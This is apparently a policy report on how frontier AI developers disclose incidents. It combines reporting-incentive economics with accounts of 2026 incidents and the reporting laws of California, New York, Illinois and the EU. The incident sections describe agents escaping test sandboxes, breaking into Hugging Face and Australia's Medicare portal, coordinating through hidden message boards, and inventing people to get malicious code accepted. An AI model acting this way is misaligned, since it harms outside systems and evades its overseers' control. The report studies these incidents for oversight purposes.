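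In practice, the EPA has seldom sought the money that firms saved by violating the rules. It did so in under 1 percent of more than 10,500 disclosures, according to Winston & Strawn. Suppose a firm could save 15 by skipping a safety check, with a 20 percent chance of being caught and having to repay the 15 plus a gravity-based penalty of 100. It expects to pay 0.2 × 115, or 23, which is more than it would save, so it does the check. If the firm can avoid the penalty by reporting itself, it gains nothing from skipping the check as long as it must repay the 15, but it keeps the 15 if the EPA doesn't seek repayment.

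The damage is probably limited, because many disclosed violations saved the firm little and the rule against repeats stops a facility from using this tactic every year. Skipping AI safety tests could save a firm much more, particularly if it let a developer release a model months before its rivals. A supervisor that waived repayment of that saving would remove most of the deterrent.

A reduced penalty can be worthwhile even if it makes firms somewhat less careful. Robert Innes showed that when damage grows over time, a regulator may do best to set the penalty for self-reporting below the expected penalty for staying silent, because early repair can prevent more harm than weaker deterrence causes. Damage grows this way when a pollutant spreads through groundwater, or when a faulty model wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a week until someone outside the firm finds out. The case for a reduced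 penalty is weaker when an AI failure does all its harm within an hour, because a prompt report can warn others but cannot undo the damage.

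## What AI developers disclosed, and when, in the incidents of 2026

Economists could study the EPA's policy by comparing thousands of facilities, but there are only a handful of frontier AI cases to study. Nearly all are from 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems or used them without permission while developers were training or testing the agents. Developers had few clear rules about when to report such incidents. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies decided for themselves how, when and what to disclose.

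Four dates matter in each case: when the event happened, when the company discovered it, when the company told the victim or an authority, and when the public heard. A company needs some time after discovery to work out what happened, but a long delay in telling the victim or an authority is closer to under-reporting than a long delay in discovering the event.

| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | Victim or authority told | Public told |
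|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July | July | Hugging Face found the breach itself; OpenAI notified the EU | Mid-July by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | May | – | No formal report to the EU by September 18 | September 11, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents and a German wiki | – | Weeks before OpenAI confirmed it | No report to the EU | By mid-September |
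| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23, by the prime minister |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | – | – | – | September, after a newspaper asked |
| Claude's intrusions during Anthropic's tests | – | – | – | July 30 to September 9 |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | May and August | – | By October | October |
| Anthropic model's false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October |

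A dash means the accounts cited below give no date. The table includes only incidents that someone has disclosed, so it cannot show what share of all incidents developers report. People learned of these incidents from outside researchers, government testers, hacked companies and the developers themselves, according to the think tank GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### Hugging Face

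In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used one of OpenAI's internal servers as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI described the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

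Hugging Face disclosed the breach before anyone had publicly named the attacker. The following week, on July 21, OpenAI said that its models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI had discovered this partly by chance. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

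OpenAI admitted responsibility within about two and a half weeks of the attack, which came after an outage on July 4. But it had seen signs of trouble earlier. In May, agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server and found an indirect way to reach the internet. On July 4 they overloaded the server and caused the outage. OpenAI then deleted the messages and repaired the flaw the agents had used. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, OpenAI missed several such warnings and failed to act on others.

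The July 4 outage was already an AI incident by the definition used here, because the agents had gone beyond the limits set for them. Voluntary federal guidance published in October similarly counts significant actions of this kind as incidents, even if they affect nobody outside the developer (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A supervisor who had heard about the outage that week could have asked what else the agents were able to reach.

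### Incidents the companies had not noticed

Because of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar cases and found the Australian one. On June 19, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. It had trouble finding the figures, so it gained access to non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

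Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on September 10. The email came 83 days after the breach. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI is known to have noticed the breach, so faster reporting alone would have removed only the remaining 29 days, about a third of the delay.

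Late detection also explains most of the delay in reporting the false police tip. An Anthropic model under test sent the tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, at most about two weeks later. According to Hoefer, the police criticised the whole delay of roughly two months. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but weak evidence about its willingness to report.

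Another Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

OpenAI and Anthropic could both have monitored more closely, but there is no evidence that either kept monitoring weak to avoid having something to report. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. In both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI had applied fewer safeguards to the internal models, although outsiders are least likely to spot problems with models deployed internally.

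Outsiders sometimes noticed incidents before the developers did. Independent security researchers revealed on September 11 that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The research lab Transluce linked OpenAI to groups of agents that had probed an Australian health institute and two American websites in May and June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

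Supervisors can also run tests themselves. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave internet access to agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case they invented people to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The government already had the logs, so it did not need either company to report what had happened.

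### Incidents judged too minor to report

OpenAI notified the EU AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not the RubyGems one. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the RubyGems registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

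OpenAI may have had nothing serious to report if it was right about that, but if the researchers were right, it had missed or misjudged an attempted break-in. OpenAI's public explanation does not make clear when it first knew of the activity, so the report could be missing because the company detected the activity late, read the rules narrowly, or honestly disagreed about what the agents did.

The German wiki incident is a clearer case of a company knowing about an event and not publicising it. OpenAI agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board, and OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office either. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security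 breaches and serious harm, but filling a wiki with agents' messages is not obviously either. Euractiv thought the pattern suggested that OpenAI was interpreting its duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

Thresholds can also screen out near misses. OpenAI's review identified activity at four Australian agencies, and it told them on different days.

| Agency | What OpenAI said its models did | Told |
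|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Gained non-public access, ran commands and retrieved internal files | September 10 |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and retrieved survey statistics | September 10 |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used a public mapping tool and received some technical records | September 18 |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public statistics; failed to bypass access controls | September 24 |

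OpenAI said the activity at the last agency, the health institute, fell below its disclosure thresholds because the access seemed consistent with what the public could see. But the agents had also tried to get past the institute's controls. According to Information Age, the agent that broke into the Medicare website did so after it failed to reach non-public data at the institute. OpenAI told the institute about this near miss only after the prime minister had made the affair public.

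Even the Medicare case is open to dispute. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined old versions of the website and found that it had allowed guest access, so some of what the agent did may have been allowed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether the episode was a hack. The Record analyzed the site before OpenAI added that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the logs.

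### Waiting until the investigation ended

OpenAI said it waited 29 days after discovering the Medicare breach to send its email because it wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. Novartis had given much the same reason for its late report about Zolgensma. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI had some reason to wait, because it was searching an enormous number of records and an early warning could have been wrong about which systems its models had entered. But the email it eventually sent was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI said the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas its public statement on September 28 listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes that statement at length.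 OpenAI may have learned more between the email and the statement, but if so, the month's wait had given the agency less certainty than intended.

Whether 29 days is late depends on the standard. It is within the 45-day limit that the FDA once proposed for reporting suspected falsification of data, but longer than the 15 days that drug companies get to report serious side effects and the 72 hours that European pilots get to report safety events. The two shorter deadlines suit a breach better, because the victim may have a vulnerability to fix. Services Australia could not start checking its website until OpenAI notified it.

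OpenAI also chose a slow route, emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which the agency checked only once a day. Nearly 36 hours passed before anyone there began to handle the message, and the agency did not confirm the weakness until September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator were told nine days after the email. The Australian government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, and a company gains little by reporting promptly if the government is slow to act on the report.

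Earlier in September, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. The meeting was a missed opportunity to tell the government, but Marles's account does not show whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

### Disclosure when a journalist asked

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Google might already have been planning an announcement, so this is weak evidence of what it would have done if the newspaper hadn't asked. It does show that Google had information it could publish but hadn't yet published.

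Security teams often warn victims privately, help them with repairs and publish afterwards. A developer may therefore have told the three companies promptly even if it stayed silent in public for a long time, so a supervisor should ask about private notice and public disclosure separately. Each contractor that knows about an incident, such as the outside laboratory, is also another possible source for a journalist, which makes the incident more likely to be discovered if the developer says nothing.

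Anthropic seems to have done better with its test intrusions, at least in publishing them. Between July 30 and September 9, it disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) called the conduct misaligned and reckless but found that the models had not tried to conceal it.

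These disclosures came after Hugging Face had made the problem front-page news. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. One company's disclosure seems to have prompted others to look. News of United's near miss could have helped TWA in the same way if anyone had passed it on.

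### OpenAI's apology and its new framework

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach at the United Nations on September 23. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), he called it "fundamentally unacceptable" and said OpenAI had taken far too long to inform his government. OpenAI apologised on September 28. It wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had used Australian government websites in ways "they were not authorised to" and that it "should have handled our response better".

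OpenAI also said that it had added network restrictions and monitoring to its research systems. It offered the affected agencies technical help and credits from a $1 billion fund. On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). OpenAI admitted at the inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Kwon promised changes including immediate incident reporting (Dynamic Business, *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*).

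By then OpenAI had a new reporting process. When it confirmed the wiki incident, it said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such cases. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. It released six reports with the framework, covering behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described the framework as a new way to report safety problems inside the company.

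An internal process may bring out failures that engineers would otherwise keep to themselves, but it lets OpenAI decide which cases qualify. The framework appeared six days after OpenAI emailed Services Australia and eight days before it told the Australian health institute, whose case it considered too minor. Outsiders could judge the framework better if each report gave the dates of the event, its discovery and the first notice to anyone affected. Without those dates, they can't tell whether a company that reports steadily is finding problems quickly or disclosing them months late.

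### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on American exchanges have an older duty to disclose bad news in their SEC filings. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often AI incidents appear in those filings. They started with 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and July 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news coverage. They could match 307 of these to 21 American companies that file with the SEC. Most of the rest involved private companies, people or organisations they could not identify with confidence.

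For each incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events from the following 12 months. They sorted the results by the most specific passage they found. The examples in this table are based on a hypothetical case in which a self-driving car injures a pedestrian.

| What the filings contained | Example | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | A description of the crash | 4 | 1.3% |
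| Only a legal consequence of it | An investigation into the company's cars | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about the technology or the harm | "Autonomous vehicles may cause injuries" | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | – | 22 | 7.2% |

The search seems to have been thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing they had missed. Rechecking the borderline cases moved only one incident from the second group to the first. The general warnings were often only loosely related to the incidents, since just 84 of the 278 mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved.

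Securities law requires companies to disclose what is material, roughly what a reasonable investor would probably consider important, so this should not be read as 300 violations. Whether an uncertain outcome is material depends on both its likelihood and its size. Suppose an incident has a 10 percent chance of costing Alphabet, Google's parent, $50 million. The expected cost of $5 million is trivial for a company that earns more than $100 billion a year. Alphabet accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents and Meta for 81. Chincholikar and Chawla rated 215 of them as limited in severity. No American rule during the period specifically required companies to report AI incidents to investors.

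The few incidents that appeared in the filings had mostly cost money or led to formal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving unit, Cruise. Severity by itself made no detectable difference to whether an incident was disclosed. Two of the 42 severe incidents received a specific or legal disclosure, but there were only seven such disclosures in total, too few to rule out a large effect.

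These results apply only partly to reporting to supervisors. The incidents had already been in the news, so the companies were not keeping them secret, and a company that told investors nothing may have told a regulator everything. The study also cannot cover failures that stayed inside a company, which are the ones supervisors most need to hear about. But with supervisors as with investors, a reporting duty with a high threshold produces few reports even when every company obeys it. A company can warn every year that AI might cause harm without having to disclose harm that has already occurred.

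The study did not cover private companies, and Anthropic was still private when it disclosed its incidents. In October it filed for a stock market listing. If the listing goes ahead, its lawyers will have to decide whether any later intrusion is material, knowing that shareholders can sue over that decision.

### What followed disclosure

The Hugging Face incident was OpenAI's most fully documented, and it caused the company the most trouble. According to Fischer and Presta, the EU AI Office judged OpenAI's notice about the incident insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

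California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). GovAI noted that California officials had earlier said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A company can therefore be sued over an incident that it was not required to report.

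The Australian government set up a taskforce, referred the breach to a parliamentary committee and began looking into whether OpenAI had broken the law. As of September 24 it had imposed no sanction. The affair strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. But after OpenAI apologised, Albanese said the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

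Anthropic's visa applications had milder consequences. The State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. A White House task force responded by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly, and it put an official in charge of designing a process for this.

### Does this teach firms to report?

A company lawyer could see this record as a reason to stay silent. OpenAI searched its own files, found a breach that Australia had not noticed, reported it and ended up before a parliamentary inquiry. The Coors brewery had a similar experience when its own review uncovered illegal emissions. Candid reports can also become evidence. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI's technical report describes agents misusing its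 server in May and causing an outage in early July. These facts help anyone arguing that the later attack was foreseeable.

The reporting inequality leads to the same conclusion. If a report becomes public and the law sets no fine for silence, the earlier invented costs of 30 for lawsuits and reputation and 12 for scrutiny mean that reporting costs 42 for certain. Silence costs 42 only if someone finds out, so the company does better by keeping quiet. It should report only if being found out would cost much more than confessing, at least 84 with an even chance of exposure and at least 210 with a one-in-five chance.

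Developers disclosed incidents that nobody outside appears to have known about, including Anthropic's visa applications. They may have thought that exposure was likely or that a cover-up would be very damaging. OpenAI and Anthropic also tell customers, staff and governments that they take safety seriously, and hiding a breach would damage that claim more than disclosing it. Some employees may have thought that the victims ought to know. It is not possible to tell from the record which of these motives led to the disclosures.

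Those who argue for silence also blame disclosure for problems that the incidents themselves caused. Hugging Face had discovered and published its breach before OpenAI said anything, so OpenAI could not have avoided scrutiny by staying quiet. California's lawsuit, as reported, concerns the safeguards, not the decision to disclose. In Australia, much of the anger was about the delay, so an earlier report would have reduced it. The RubyGems, wiki and Gemini incidents all became public anyway, though any incident that a developer successfully concealed would be missing from this list.

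A fair test of whether prompt disclosure earns a company lighter treatment would need two similar incidents, one reported at once and the other late. The visa applications and the Medicare breach come closest, since in both a model misused a government website while its developer was training or testing it. Anthropic was treated more leniently over the visa applications than OpenAI was over the Medicare breach. But Anthropic's model submitted forms through a public page, whereas OpenAI's retrieved internal files, and Anthropic disclosed its incident five months after the first applications. The difference in treatment probably reflects what the models did more than how quickly the companies disclosed it.

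Developers have not yet seen a clear benefit from reporting early. No authority has publicly given a developer a smaller penalty because it came forward, or a larger one because it did not. Albanese's praise has some value to a company that wants to do business in Australia, but it came after the apology, and another developer would find it hard to count on similar praise. A developer that found a breach now would know that reporting it could bring investigators, but would have to guess what might happen if it stayed silent.

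## What the law makes frontier developers report

A developer's risk from staying silent depends partly on whether the law requires it to report. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no US federal law that generally requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour it discovers in testing. Other laws apply only once certain kinds of harm have occurred. A listed company, for example, has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it matters to investors. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have created reporting duties specifically for frontier developers.

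### Three states with one definition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

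- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

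A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

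The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

New York and Illinois adopted the same definition of an incident but require developers to report one within 72 hours. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier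 AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as one of the law's most distinctive features.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe it | "Without undue delay" |
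| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, only large developers face these fines. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents, but these laws set no fine for ignoring it.

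### The EU's "serious incidents"

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act uses this category for the most capable models.

The definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

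- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, so it can cover much smaller events than the American laws do. It is also less clear. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies have complained about the confusion.

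A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The count starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

The European Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report. It has published a reporting template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. But whether a company reported may still become public. For example, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems.

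### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials placed the attack below the state's reporting threshold. Their reasons do not appear to be public, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the law's definition and reached a similar but more tentative view.

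Three of the four kinds of incident require more actual harm than the breach caused. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, for example, but nobody was hurt. The fourth kind, deception, has three parts.

The first part requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which might qualify. But they may also have just used every means available, and in July it was not public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The second part is easier to satisfy, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the last part, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to show, because the breach did limited financial damage and fell far short of mass injury.

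A cautious lawyer could have advised OpenAI to report anyway. The law's test is whether an incident demonstrates increased risk, not whether it came close to a catastrophe. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions models carrying out unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control, and OpenAI's agents had done both. But now that officials have taken the narrower view, the next developer with a similar breach has a good reason to take it too.

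Lawyers also disagree about the AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the breach was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording gives some support to the view that this breach was reportable, because the agents compromised part of a company's infrastructure, and the Act counts indirect harm to property without saying how large the harm must be. The code of practice also expects signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary and cannot extend what the Act requires.

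Other lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI was running a test, and one of the two models was unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents ended up in a real company's systems. But OpenAI had not meant to test them there, and that exception does not clearly cover an accidental escape.

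The exemption makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had a reporting duty for the unreleased model. It is a weaker defence for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but that doesn't show it had to, because a company may report as a precaution even if its lawyers see no duty.

### How thresholds and clocks affect reporting

A threshold based on harm mainly produces reports of events that would become known anyway, such as a model contributing to 50 deaths. The July 4 outage at OpenAI could have warned a supervisor about the later attack, but it fell far below the state threshold.

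The threshold also encourages developers to interpret their duty narrowly, and they decide whether an event qualifies based on evidence that only they hold. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident shows about future risk, until they have the information a report is supposed to provide. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as events that reveal unexpected capabilities or safety failures.

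Deadlines create a different problem. Suppose a monitoring system flags an agent on March 1 for switching off some of its own logs. An engineer reads the alert on March 10 and sees enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The company's investigation confirms it on April 10.

In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on March 13. In California, the company could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only on April 10, making the report due on April 25. New York and Illinois leave less room for a slow investigation. But in all three states, the nine days before anyone read the alert don't count, and if nobody had ever read it, the reporting period would never have started. American pilots have less room to delay, because their ten days run from when they knew or should have known of a violation.

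The state laws put some pressure on large developers to check promptly for incidents. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the state can fine it for not following the framework. A company that promised to review alerts within a day but took nine days could therefore be fined. But the company writes the framework itself, so it has a reason to promise as little as it can.

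### When the fine is small

A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, and less than an hour of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue.

In the reporting inequality, a developer compares the cost of reporting with the cost of being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. SB 53 sets no penalty for an incident that the developer reports on time, so the cost of reporting comes from scrutiny and possible leaks. Suppose questions from officials would delay a new model by a week and cost the $10 billion developer $10 million in sales. If the developer considered only this delay and the fine, it would do better to stay silent unless the chance of being caught was above about 91 percent. With the EU's maximum fine, which would be $300 million for this company, that threshold falls to about 3 percent.

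Lawsuits and damage to a developer's reputation can matter more than California's fine. If exposure would cost the developer another $50 million, and a confidential report had a 10 percent chance of leaking, reporting would be cheaper once the chance of being caught exceeded about 25 percent. Scrutiny may cost less in California than in this example, because SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to delay a release.

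All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which reduces the chance of a leak. Like the rules for bank examinations and airline disclosures, these exemptions protect the government's copy but not the developer's logs. Officials may pass incident reports to other agencies, including federal ones, which makes the reports more useful but means more people could leak them.

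The public will see only anonymised totals. California must start producing these in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may still be able to guess from the totals who reported.

### Models that outsiders never see

A developer's internal deployment resembles a bank's undeclared AI because the supervisor cannot ask about a system it doesn't know exists. Once a developer releases a model, customers, researchers and journalists can find faults in it. If the model stays inside the company, outsiders usually learn of a fault only when the model affects something outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did.

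A developer's internal models can be its most powerful, whereas an undeclared tool at a bank may be minor. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. They also think the gap between internal and public models may grow as developers use AI to speed up their own research. A developer might never release its strongest model, in which case rules that apply at release would never cover it.

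SB 53 has this weakness in part. It requires a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, but defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. A separate duty requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York and Illinois have similar rules, but a developer in New York needs the state's agreement to change the schedule.

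The word "any" weakens this duty. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to do them badly or skip them. Skipping assessments entirely would be hard to defend, because a developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal risks. The developer could more easily defend a shallow assessment, which would also give it less to report.

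None of the three laws explicitly requires developers to list their internal models or say what they use them for. From 2027, large developers must file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, but the items the laws specify are mostly names, addresses, owners and contacts. Both states can ask for more, and if they asked for a list of internal models, with the uses and safeguards of each, they would have something close to the inventory a bank examiner can request.

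Auditors may also see more of what happens inside a company, because from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to give them all the materials they reasonably need. The audit covers the framework and the internal-use summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in a different part of the act. An auditor could still find an unreported incident while checking whether the developer follows its own procedures for identifying incidents.

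### Asking the developer directly

The AI Office can also demand information. It gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties.

The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of its investigation of them because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

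Staying silent about an event is riskier for a developer once the AI Office has asked for information. A developer that decides an event was too minor to report can defend that decision as a reading of the law. If the AI Office then asks about such events and the developer leaves this one out, its answer is incomplete, and the Act allows a separate fine for that. Requests work best when they are precise. A developer can answer "describe your monitoring" in general terms, but it would find it hard to answer "list every case since January in which an agent reached a system outside its test environment" without mentioning the case.

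SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar power, so the office may have to rely on the short description in the developer's report. Such a report on the Hugging Face breach could have left out how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have investigative powers to get such details.

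### Employees who report

An employee can tell a supervisor about an incident that the supervisor would not have known to ask about. If 20 people know of an incident and each independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 46 percent. If the company lets only five people know, that chance drops to about 14 percent, so secrecy around an internal model also makes a report to the supervisor less likely.

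*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what leads people to come forward. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 facts, including the whistleblower's motives. Where they give a range, the lower figure counts unclear cases as "no" and the upper counts them as "yes".

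| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, perhaps among others | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive, perhaps among others | 27% |
| First reported to someone outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last reported to someone outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
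| Career suffered | 43–57% |

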